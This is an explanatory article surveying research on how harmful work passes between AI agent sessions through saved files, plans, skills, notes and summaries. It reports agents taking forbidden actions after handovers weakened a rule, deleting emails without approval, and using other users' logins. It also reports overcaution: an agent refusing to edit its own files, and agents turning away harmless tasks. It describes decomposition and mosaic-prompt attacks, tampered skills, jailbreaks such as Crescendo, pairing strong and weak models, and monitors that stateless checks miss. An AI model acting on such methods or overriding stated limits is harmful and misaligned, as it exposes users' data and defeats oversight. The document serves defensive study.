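# How files, scripts and notes carry harmful work from one AI agent session to the next

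## Agent sessions, saved files and refusals

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running code, querying a database or sending an email. Agents often work on a job in several separate runs, and a new run normally starts with the saved files but without the earlier conversation. A model may refuse a harmful request in one run, but the code, plans and notes from that run can remain on disk, where a later run can use them without seeing any sign of the refusal. Harm can then happen in steps, none of which looks alarming to the model or the safety software at the time.

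### What an agent keeps and what it loses

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office, software and research work, separates the model from the harness and the workspace. The model decides what to do next. The harness is the program around the model, and the workspace holds the files, applications, records and messages that the agent works on. In each round, the harness combines the task, recent observations and any retained notes into one text for the model, which responds with an answer or a proposed action, such as opening a spreadsheet. The harness carries out any proposed action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

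That body of text is the context, which is everything the model can read when it decides what to do next. Before the user types anything, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, loads into the context instruction files, notes from earlier work, the names of available tools and short descriptions of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. The context then grows with each file the agent opens, each user message and each model reply. Several current models accept a million tokens (word fragments) of context.

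A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context. In *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a session as over when the context is wiped, when a fresh agent process starts, or when the work passes to an agent in another role that does not share the same working notes. Handovers between roles can happen within minutes, so one afternoon's work may cross several session boundaries. Claude Code, for example, can give a research task to a subagent, a helper with a separate context that returns only a summary and a little metadata. A bigger context window does not remove session boundaries, because it lets a session run longer without changing what carries over to the next one.

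A long session can also lose text before it ends. When the context is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary and re-reads up to five recently modified files, so a warning from the first hour survives only if it is in the summary. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a paper on long-lived teams of Claude Code agents, treats this as a milder form of the loss that happens when a session ends, one that can leave an agent less clear about its role, current task and outstanding commitments.

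A bare large language model forgets everything between sessions, according to *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Continuity comes from artifacts, which are anything an agent reads or writes that outlasts a session, such as code, a plan, a note, a log or a retrieved document. Artifacts are kept in an artifact store, such as a folder, a database or a ticket system, where later sessions can read them. Most are read only when an agent opens them, but some load automatically. According to Anthropic, two things carry knowledge from one Claude Code session to the next: instruction files that people write, and notes that the agent writes from its user's corrections and preferences.

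When a team of agents finishes a session in recent versions of Claude Code, the program deletes the team's configuration but keeps its task list.

### Refusals and monitors

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a person who asks how to whittle a knife. The model should explain how, but should decline if the person adds that the knife is for killing a sister. It may then stay more wary "for the remainder of the interaction", even if the person claims to have been joking or changes the subject.

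That lasting wariness depends on the refusal history, meaning the earlier refusals, warnings and stated purposes still in the model's context. A new session starts without that history, so the question about whittling looks ordinary again. An agent could in principle write a refusal into a note that the next session loads, but Claude Code's automatic notes have a different purpose, and a file of code or figures has no natural place for such a record.

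Developers do not rely on the model's judgement alone. Under the constitution, Claude need not be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy it can have their own safeguards. One safeguard is a monitor, a program that checks requests, answers or actions and can block them or raise an alarm. The monitor is often a guard model, a separate model that labels content as harmful or benign.

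The monitor that Lin and colleagues analyse screens every step as it happens. It receives the user's request and the immediate output of the agent's tools, but no information about where the files involved came from. It is stateless, meaning it judges each request or session alone, whereas a stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, sessions or accounts. Many of the safeguards that researchers have evaluated still judge only a single prompt or action. When the monitor is stateless, a change of session takes the same evidence away from both the model and the monitor, so two layers of protection that look independent can fail together.

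### The weekly file

Suppose that on Monday an employee asks a company's agent to summarise the customer records and save the result to a shared folder. On Thursday a new session receives a request to send "the weekly file", which is that summary, to an address outside the company. Both requests are routine for a business. The monitor judges an internal summary with no recipient on Monday, and a file name and an address on Thursday. Customer data has left the company, although neither session contained a request to send customer data to an outsider.

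Looking inside the file would help the agent in some cases. An agent can attach a file without reading it, and then none of the contents enter its context. If it does read the summary of customer records, it finds customer details, but an outside auditor might be entitled to receive them. To settle whether the file should be sent, the agent would need to know why someone made it and who agreed to its release, and the summary may not contain either fact.

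The constitution offers a way to think about requests like Thursday's, which is to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Anthropic suggests that this can help when someone splits a harmful task into chunks that seem harmless. It helps less here, because nearly all of the thousand people asking an agent to send the weekly file would want a routine delivery, and an agent that refused them all would be useless in an office. The exercise works better when a chunk looks at least slightly suspicious by itself.

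Lin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent saves a snippet to a shared file and a different agent emails it to a contact list days later as part of a routine job. They formally model sessions that share a store, and they propose lineage tags, labels that would stay with a file and record its origin.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises customer support records in one session and submits the summary to a support portal in the next. An attacker has tampered with the skills for both jobs. In the first session, the agent saves an extra delivery request with the summary. In the second, it submits the summary as the user asked, but also sends a copy to a destination the user never approved. Across the seven models tested, 53.0% of all runs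 completed the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal, so a completed task is poor evidence that no attack took place.

### Who causes the harm

The weekly file could leave the company in the same way for very different reasons, and the reason affects which defence has a chance.

The same person may be using both sessions to extract the data. In this kind of attack, called a decomposition attack, the person splits a harmful goal into requests that are each permissible and combines the results. Only the person knows the full purpose. Lin and colleagues test an attack of this kind. Its files look like ordinary data and contain no hidden commands, so a scanner that searches for malicious instructions finds none.

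A third party may instead plant material for someone else's agent. The attacker studied by Xu and colleagues puts text into an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and does nothing further. The attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory, but the agent saves the text itself and a later session acts on it. Clearing the chat history between sessions does not help, because the attack is in the saved files. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) adds that agents can resist direct attacks and complete benign tasks properly, yet remain substantially vulnerable when a later request reuses saved material. The user here is a victim whose own requests are all honest. A stateful monitor that compared those requests for signs of bad intent would find none, though it might catch a person who deliberately spread harmful work across sessions.

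It is also possible that nobody means any harm. Monday's employee may have intended the summary for colleagues, and Thursday's employee may have thought the weekly file held sales figures. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a situation many developers will recognise. Someone debugging a connection asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the key findings, and the agent saves the passwords in its permanent notes.

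*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent retrieves and uses another user's login when several people share its memory. The shared store held 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's login. The agents rarely used these logins. One model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another.

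In a stress test, however, the memory lacked the user's own login and presented one belonging to someone else as the user's record. Each of the seven models acted in the wrong person's account in at least 28 of 35 runs. In 29 runs, the agent used someone else's access and still passed the official test of task success, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the mistake. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, which suggests that the agents went wrong largely because the notes left out a fact that was available when they were written. Because So and colleagues designed the test to be high-risk, its rates don't show how often this happens in practice.

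Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, treat the same kind of unintended contamination between users as a problem in its own right. A single user can cause something similar. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran everyday 24-turn conversations with a personal assistant agent and scored how its saved files changed. Higher scores meant the files encouraged the agent to ask for confirmation less often, use its tools more freely or act more on its own. With GPT-5.4, the average score was 5.47 after routine conversations and between 5.03 and 5.96 after matching conversations that contained one planted instruction. By this measure, ordinary chat did about as much damage as an attack, but the score covers only what the agent writes down and doesn't measure any harm it goes on to do.

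Most of the evidence concerns users and third parties who act deliberately. Honest workflows have been studied less, and when harmful work carries over by accident in one of them, there is no attacker for an investigator to find.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model past its safeguards, usually within one conversation. Some take many turns. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually until the model produces something it would have refused at the outset. When Lin and colleagues removed the first turn from such conversations, the attack succeeded 44% of the time, and when they removed the first three, it succeeded 29% of the time. Because the attacker needs the build-up to be in the context, a monitor can inspect it.

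Anthropic has built a defence on that fact. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for answers, with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier, about half the rate. Two is a small number, and the systems protected different models, but the result fits the idea that an answer that looks innocent alone is easier to judge beside the question that produced it.

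A classifier of this kind receives the full conversation, but that covers only one session. On Thursday it would receive a request, a file name, an outside address and perhaps the text of the summary, but not Monday's session.

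## What a saved file tells the next session

How much an agent can work out in a later session depends on what it wrote down in earlier ones. Agents save files so that work can continue, which requires results, tools and next steps but rarely the reasons someone hesitated. The information lost varies by type of file, and researchers have measured these losses mostly on harmless work.

### Code and skills

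Working code is the easiest thing to pass on, because the next agent can run it without understanding it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) set out to measure what code leaves out. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 repair jobs on real software projects, froze the files, and gave them to a successor with the original task description. Some successors also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary of it, or notes with set fields for things like test results and remaining doubts.

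A successor that had only the files could not tell what the first agent had tested, what had failed or why a file had changed, so it had to find out again. Adding a log or notes cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%, but had less effect on whether the successor solved the task. When Qwen, an open-weight model, took over from an earlier Qwen session, it solved 46.4% of tasks with the files alone and 50.8% to 52.5% with a log or notes. The gap is small partly because the saved code already worked in 61 of the 181 cases, so the successor only had to leave it intact. A successor can use finished code without an explanation, whatever the code is for, but an explanation helps more when the code is unfinished. In the 110 cases where work remained, the three successor models solved between 13.6% and 23.6% with the files alone, and between 23.6% and 28.2% with whichever record worked best for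 each model.

A saved skill passes on a method as well as a result, but its value depends on who wrote it and how well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports that on 30 app-based tasks, the same model succeeded 23% of the time without saved skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with faulty ones. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves brought no measurable benefit. A harmful project that relies on skills an agent wrote for itself can therefore fail because those skills are poor.

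### Plans and permissions

A partial plan lists the next steps and often includes claims about what somebody has approved. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how such claims change as work moves between agents. In a typical task, an agent must send a summary to a vendor, but a required security review has not happened. One agent with all the facts identifies the obstacle. A second step produces a plan, summary or note, and another agent acts on that text without seeing the underlying policy.

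The first agent identified the obstacle in all 1,296 main runs. When the handover text repeated the obstacle directly, no later agent took the forbidden action. When the writer made it part of an existing plan, 65.3% of the texts no longer presented it as an obstacle, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 29.2% of runs. When the writer left the problem for someone else to handle, that figure was 60.8%.

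The handovers often still mentioned the missing approval. One described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and another presented an expired exception as a precedent for going ahead. A later agent can therefore read about the missing approval and still treat the action as permitted.

In replays of 64 weakened handovers, agents took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the missing information: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. Sun and colleagues designed the handovers to put pressure on the obstacle, so their rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office plan goes wrong.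 The results do show that a file needs to state what follows from a fact as well as the fact itself. In the weekly file, "do not send outside the company without approval" would work better than "contains customer details".

### Notes on progress

Agents also keep notes specifically for resuming a job, as attackers have done in real campaigns. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) tested whether such a note can replace the full history of the work. They work at Corvic, whose agents coordinate through a shared task board, but they ran the pilot as a simulation rather than on the company's live system.

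A small commercial model migrated 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time. Partway through, it discovered a setting it had to keep using. It then started a job lasting several hours and ended its turn. When it resumed, it had to supply four facts: the job's identifier, the number of tables already migrated, the next table in the plan and the setting. Each cell below shows successes out of 20 trials.

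| Material available on resuming | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note written from a checklist of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Note of the agent's own choosing | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Vague note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 200 tables, the resuming prompt took 639 tokens with the checklist note and 8,308 with the full history. In 17 of the 19 failures with the agent's own notes at that size, the other three facts were right and only the number of migrated tables was missing, because the agent had never written it down. Including the tokens used to write the note, a single resumption took 10,978 tokens with the checklist and 9,401 with the full history, so the checklist would save tokens only if the agent resumed several times.

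The pilot shows that a short note can let a model continue a long job when the note's writer knows what the reader will need. The rest of the history could be lost without affecting success, and in a different job the lost part could include a warning. But the model had nothing to refuse, no monitor was watching, and the test ended once the model had recalled four facts. The researchers who wrote the checklist also knew the questions in advance. A harmful project might need far more explanation to continue, and the pilot doesn't show whether a model would refuse after reading that explanation.

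A checklist helps less when the writer has not yet understood the work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight rounds with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain inherited only a 300-character note. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. In the worlds where the chain lost the most, letting writers consult the full record of earlier rounds recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, with notes no longer than before.

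The same limit plausibly applies to purpose. In a decomposition attack, the first session may never learn what its work is for, in which case even a conscientious agent can't record the purpose in its note.

Some progress records are wrong. Hunt and colleagues also looked at 16 real jobs that agents had delegated through Corvic's board. Three ended in errors, but the board listed them as done because the system marked a job done whenever the worker stopped. The next session can therefore receive a failed attempt as a completed step, though 16 jobs from one deployment can't establish a general error rate.

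### Retrieved documents

An agent that searches for information usually passes on its search query, the results and an answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this leaves out any doubts the first agent had about whether the query was right, whether two sources conflicted, or whether the answer rested on one weak page. The next agent can read the same results, but it can't recover those doubts from them. Adding a confidence score helps only a little, because a single number doesn't show which source looked unreliable.

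Documents are even less informative about purpose. The same collection of technical articles could support a safety review or an attempt to cause an accident. The query used to find them might help distinguish the two, if the agent saved it. A separate problem is that retrieved documents can contain instructions planted by an outsider.

### Automatic summaries

Three studies from 2026 found that summaries of long sessions often preserve the task but lose rules. A warning may therefore not survive in a summary, even though summaries are supposed to cover everything important.

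In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming jobs with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access and no building on the original's code. They used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, the first automatic summary of the conversation omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. Task scores for the models with the largest context windows barely changed when the software summarised more often, because the agents could reread their progress from files on disk, while the rules existed only in the conversation. In a set of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

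Losing an instruction when a session is summarised can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before summarising, the agent deleted nothing without approval in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Across their wider tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The length of the history mattered a good deal. In one set of agent sessions, methods kept about 90% of instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew towards 100,000.

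In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on requests that broke a rule stated earlier in the session. No model broke a rule while it was fully visible, but after the session was summarised, they broke rules in 30% of runs. In a subset of the tests, a separate model checked whether the summaries had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had lost it and 0% where the summary had kept it. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. Agents working from summaries by GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs, compared with 33% to 93% for summaries by two other models.

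Chen distinguishes company rules from the safety norms that developers train into a model. Violations of company rules rose by 50 percentage points after summarising, while violations of safety norms rose by only 6. A model is trained not to disclose someone's social security number, but it needs a note to follow a particular company's ban on emailing outsiders. Violations of that ban rose by 62 points. The weekly file is a similar case, because sending a file is harmful only in circumstances that the model's training could not have covered.

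All three studies tracked stated rules, not refusals. Chen opens with an imagined assistant that declines to email a contract to an outside lawyer, then sends it after its history is summarised. The example is plausible given the measurements, but a refusal takes up a whole exchange and might be more prominent in a summary than a rule mentioned once. Keeping rules outside the summary works well in either case. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions by extracting them separately, and Chen reduced violations to zero by copying the rules back in after each summary, which added about 47 tokens.

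### Harmful work that is already partly done

Saved work might also make a model more willing to help simply because less is left to do. The best-known test of this is JAWS-Bench, which Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Breaking the Code*. They asked coding agents to write malicious software in an empty workspace, complete a single unfinished malicious file, or fill in one missing function in a malicious project with several files.

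Across six models, agents complied with 60.5% of requests in the empty workspace, 77.7% with the single file and 84.0% with the larger project. GPT-4.1's rate rose most, from 33% in the empty workspace to 98% with the single file and 97% with the larger project. Agents that complied did not always produce working malware. On average, 27% of attempts in the empty workspace produced harmful code that ran without errors, compared with 4% for the single file and 31% for the larger project. Many single-file attempts failed because the agent could not edit the right part of the file.

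These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that partly finished work weakens refusals, because each workspace had its own set of tasks. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen test collections, the empty workspace reused 182 written requests from an older benchmark, the single-file test used 100 incomplete programs, and a model without the usual safeguards generated the larger projects. Some of the rise could come from differences in the wording or the tasks. Even within the empty workspace, GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of requests that named the harm openly and 49% of those that described it indirectly. Two of the six models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, complied less often with the single file than in the empty workspace, which Saha and colleagues attribute to trouble with the editing task. The models date from 2024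 and early 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

A newer experiment makes a fairer comparison, although it uses skills rather than half-written programs. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues took 200 skills from public collections and gave six models harmful tasks with and without a matching skill already installed. The average harm score of the responses was 0.27 without the skill and 0.47 with it. It rose to 0.76 when the user didn't state the harmful task and only asked the agent to read the skill and plan how to carry out its intended purpose.

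The rise from 0.27 to 0.47 is the clearer result because the user's request stayed the same, while the last condition changed both the request and how openly the user stated the aim. The benchmark is limited because it scores written plans, and because some of its categories cover medical, legal or financial advice that counts as harmful only when the agent fails to recommend human review or disclose that AI produced it. Still, its results support JAWS-Bench's main finding, using newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and a better control.

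Saved material can reduce refusals even when it is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from benign web tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. The attack success rate rose for all seven models, including from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the same amount of unrelated text had little effect, so prompt length was not the cause. The notes contained many examples of completing tasks and few of stopping. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a coding agent. After the agent built up a memory of past work, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

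### When a useful note reveals the purpose

A fresh session is not always easier to misuse. It lacks the earlier refusal, but also whatever persuaded the earlier session to cooperate. Crescendo attacks weaken without their opening turns for the same reason. A note detailed enough to resume from may also make the goal obvious, and a model that reads it without the gradual build-up may refuse.

Unfamiliar files can make an agent suspicious even when they are harmless. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for third-party code that might be malicious. In those cases it refused to edit the files and made no progress on the task. An agent that remembered creating the files would have had less reason to suspect them.

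Agents often continue harmful work even when the files reveal its purpose. The larger projects in JAWS-Bench were recognisably malicious, because Saha and colleagues kept only those that passed an automated malware analysis and a manual check. The agents completed most of them anyway. When the researchers told agents to assess the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting, compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models tested. It hardly changed for the fifth, Qwen3-235B. In many cases, then, the files already contained evidence of harm that the agent had not considered.

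How much a note reveals also depends on the work. To resume the table migration, the next session needed an identifier, a count, a name and a setting, none of which would reveal why anyone wanted the tables moved. A half-finished program with several failed attempts behind it is harder to continue without some account of what it should do. It is therefore hardest to write a useful note without revealing the purpose when the work is complicated and unfinished. The problem hardly exists for a finished tool, or for a job that can be reduced to a few routine facts.

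Developers could make notes more revealing by having agents record their refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this with agents given a mix of harmful and harmless tasks. Notes about earlier refusals made the agents more cautious with harmful requests, but the agents also began refusing harmless ones.

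## Splitting a harmful goal into permissible questions

Harmful work can pass between sessions without an agent or a shared folder. A person can ask a chatbot several ordinary questions in separate conversations, save the answers in their own notes and combine them later. This is the simplest form of decomposition attack because only text answers carry over.

Isaac Asimov described a loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics that lets several robots together poison a human, because each robot's own action looks innocent to it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) mention this loophole as a forerunner of attacks that split a harmful goal into permissible questions to a language model. They call these attacks mosaic prompts.

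### Information in safe-looking answers

Many safety tests check whether a model has produced a forbidden text. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured instead how far a model's answers had helped an attacker reach a forbidden conclusion. Their attacker was a small language model facing a multiple-choice question. If it gave the correct option a probability of p₀ before the attack and p₁ afterwards, the leakage was

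p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea which option is right.

The questions came from WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The attacker split each question into parts, put them to a larger model behind a safety filter, and combined the replies. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers. An attacker who started with a blind guess among four options and ended certain of the right one would score 1.39. Splitting the questions leaked more than PAIR in all four pairings of attacker and subject, although one of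 the differences could easily have been chance. It also set off the filter less often, with 0.34 flags per attack on biology questions compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

The same paper calculates how much usefulness a model would lose if its provider guaranteed a limit on leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus an extra term when the answers depend on one another. One defence that can enforce such a limit returns the model's real answer with a fixed probability and a blank otherwise. Suppose the most revealing answer could leak 1 unit, and a provider wanted to keep the total over ten independent answers to 0.1. Each answer could then leak only 0.01, so the model would have to return a blank 99% of the time, and honest users would lose 99% of its value. This calculation assumes the worst possible attacker and question. A provider that restricted only a few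 sensitive subjects would sacrifice far less of the model's value but would give up the guarantee.

### Combining a strong model with a weak one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows why a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them can be more useful together than either is alone to someone with a harmful goal. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The person can use the strong model for the difficult part, which it will not refuse, and the weak model for the rest.

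In one experiment, models were given 300 tasks that each called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus completed none of them on its own, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B completed 2.0% on its own, and splitting each task and answering all the parts itself raised that only slightly, to 3.3%. The success rate rose to 42.7% when Claude, the stronger model, wrote the ordinary program and Llama altered it to add the flaw.

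That pairing produced the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B, which was already fairly capable of the task, improved only from 25.3% to 31.3% with the same Claude model. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the weak model alone. GPT-4 graded the code in both experiments, and developers have long since replaced all the models involved. Both experiments show that testing each model alone can miss what two models can do together.

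The two models don't have to be used together at the time of the misuse. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions. On a set of chemical weapons tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Training on harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards did limit the harmful capability the open models gained.

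### Why a perfect filter would still fail

Even a filter that never passed a forbidden answer and never blocked a permissible one would pass every answer in an ideal decomposition attack, because every answer is permissible. In the 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe a harmful text as a set of pieces plus a structure that joins them. A stateless filter receives the pieces one at a time, and only the user may know the structure, so better judgement can't make up for the missing information.

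A provider could also forbid the pieces, but most of them have innocent uses. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the study of tampered skills by Liao, Pan and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration on different occasions. Together the questions suggest a robot, but not what it is for. As with the weekly file, refusing them would mostly turn away honest users.

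Splitting a harmful goal into permissible questions is less useful in practice than in principle, because the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. For example, a model that can output single letters can in theory supply any text, but only to someone who already knows what the text says. Splitting helps an attacker most when the answers are hard to produce but easy to combine. In some cases, the attacker could also learn from the model how to combine them.

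Judging individual requests more accurately can still reduce the number of successful attacks, because real attackers split tasks imperfectly and some of the pieces look suspicious.

### Questions that weak models fail and strong models refuse

Older benchmarks were poorly suited to measuring how much decomposition helps an attacker. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker had no reason to split the questions. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, most weak models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks after a simple jailbreak, so an attacker didn't need a strong model.

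Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more dangerous, and kept only those that passed three checks. First, three strong models that did not refuse the questions had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions. Next, safety-trained Claude models had to refuse to answer, which left 1,227. Finally, weak models had to answer incorrectly in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

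The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scored close to chance on these questions. It split each question, sent the parts to a strong model and used the replies to choose an option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with every attack limited to 12 calls to the strong model. For the last column, the researchers trained the small model to split questions better using only harmless examples.

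| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

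GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but it had no such advantage against decomposition. On the other models, the original version of decomposition never beat the best jailbreak, and the improved version beat it only on GPT-4o and o3. Decomposition is therefore most useful against models that are hard to jailbreak, and its advantage over jailbreaks is likely to grow as developers make models harder to jailbreak.

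The jump from 1.3% to 45.3% exaggerates what the attacker gained from GPT-5. Refusals count as wrong answers, but an attacker who is refused can still guess and be right about a quarter of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered the parts itself, it scored between about 28% and 33%. By that comparison, GPT-5's answers added roughly 12 to 23 percentage points. The Claude models also scored low when asked directly partly because the benchmark includes only questions that Claude models refused. GPT-5 wasn't used to choose the questions, so its score of 1.3% is better evidence of how often a strong model refuses such questions.

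Of the strong models, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The attack worked better on models that answered more. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it directly.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether Llama Guard, a guard model, could recognise the parts of dangerous questions one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 on decomposition and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training on examples from the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmless items in the decomposition test were parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which makes the test harder than telling an attack from everyday chat. Monitoring a user's requests over time worked better, at least when a stronger model judged them.

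The benchmark is a small sample of 50 multiple-choice questions, and the correct answers are based on agreement among models. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a plan. A smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Larger models and partial refusals

Liao, Wang and colleagues tested open-ended plans instead, starting from 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from exam cheating to bioterrorism. An open model with its refusals removed turned each aim into five neutrally worded questions. One of eight other models answered them in isolation, and the first model combined the answers into a plan. Because only the answering model changed, differences between the plans should mostly reflect how useful its answers were.

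Four language models compared the plans in pairs and picked the more practically helpful one. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to supply more useful answers than the smallest one. Differences between families were harder to attribute to size. DeepSeek-Chat did worse than several smaller models, probably in part because it refused 11.07% of the questions outright, far more than any other model.

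GPT-5.2 refused outright in only 1.80% of its answers. In another 19.23%, the highest share of any model, it expressed reluctance or withheld something but still gave information relevant to the question. Its answers still led to some of the plans that the judges rated most useful. A partial refusal that would be reassuring in an ordinary conversation can therefore give usable fragments to someone collecting them.

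It is less clear that GPT-5.2 should have withheld those fragments. In one example, the model declined to help with a false emergency alert and instead described what makes genuine warnings credible, which is useful to anyone who runs a public warning system. The question still mentioned a false alert, so the rewriting had not made every question as innocent as intended. In some of the partial refusals, the model may have noticed a clue that a more careful attacker would have removed.

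The usefulness ratings are the weakest part of the study. In the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B, all four judges agreed on a winner for only 20.5% of the aims. When judges scored each plan separately from 0 to 1, even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. The scores reflect how convincing and specific a plan is, and a plan can be both and still fail. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed this risk in a different automatic method, which scores chemistry instructions by their technical keywords. It caught only 10.5% of the mistakes they had planted, while a method that compared instructions step by step caught 50.9%.

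Liao and colleagues did not compare split questions with direct requests, so their experiment shows which models gave more useful parts but not how much splitting helped.

### A bound on the combined risk

The same study includes a theorem about why better models might be riskier in this setting. Training pushes a model towards the pattern of answers in its training data. A model with unlimited data and capacity would match that pattern exactly, and its answers serve as a reference. Let R be the deployed risk, meaning the probability that k answers from the real model combine into something forbidden, and let R* be the same probability for the reference answers. Let Δ be the average difference between the two sets of answers to a single question, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The theorem gives

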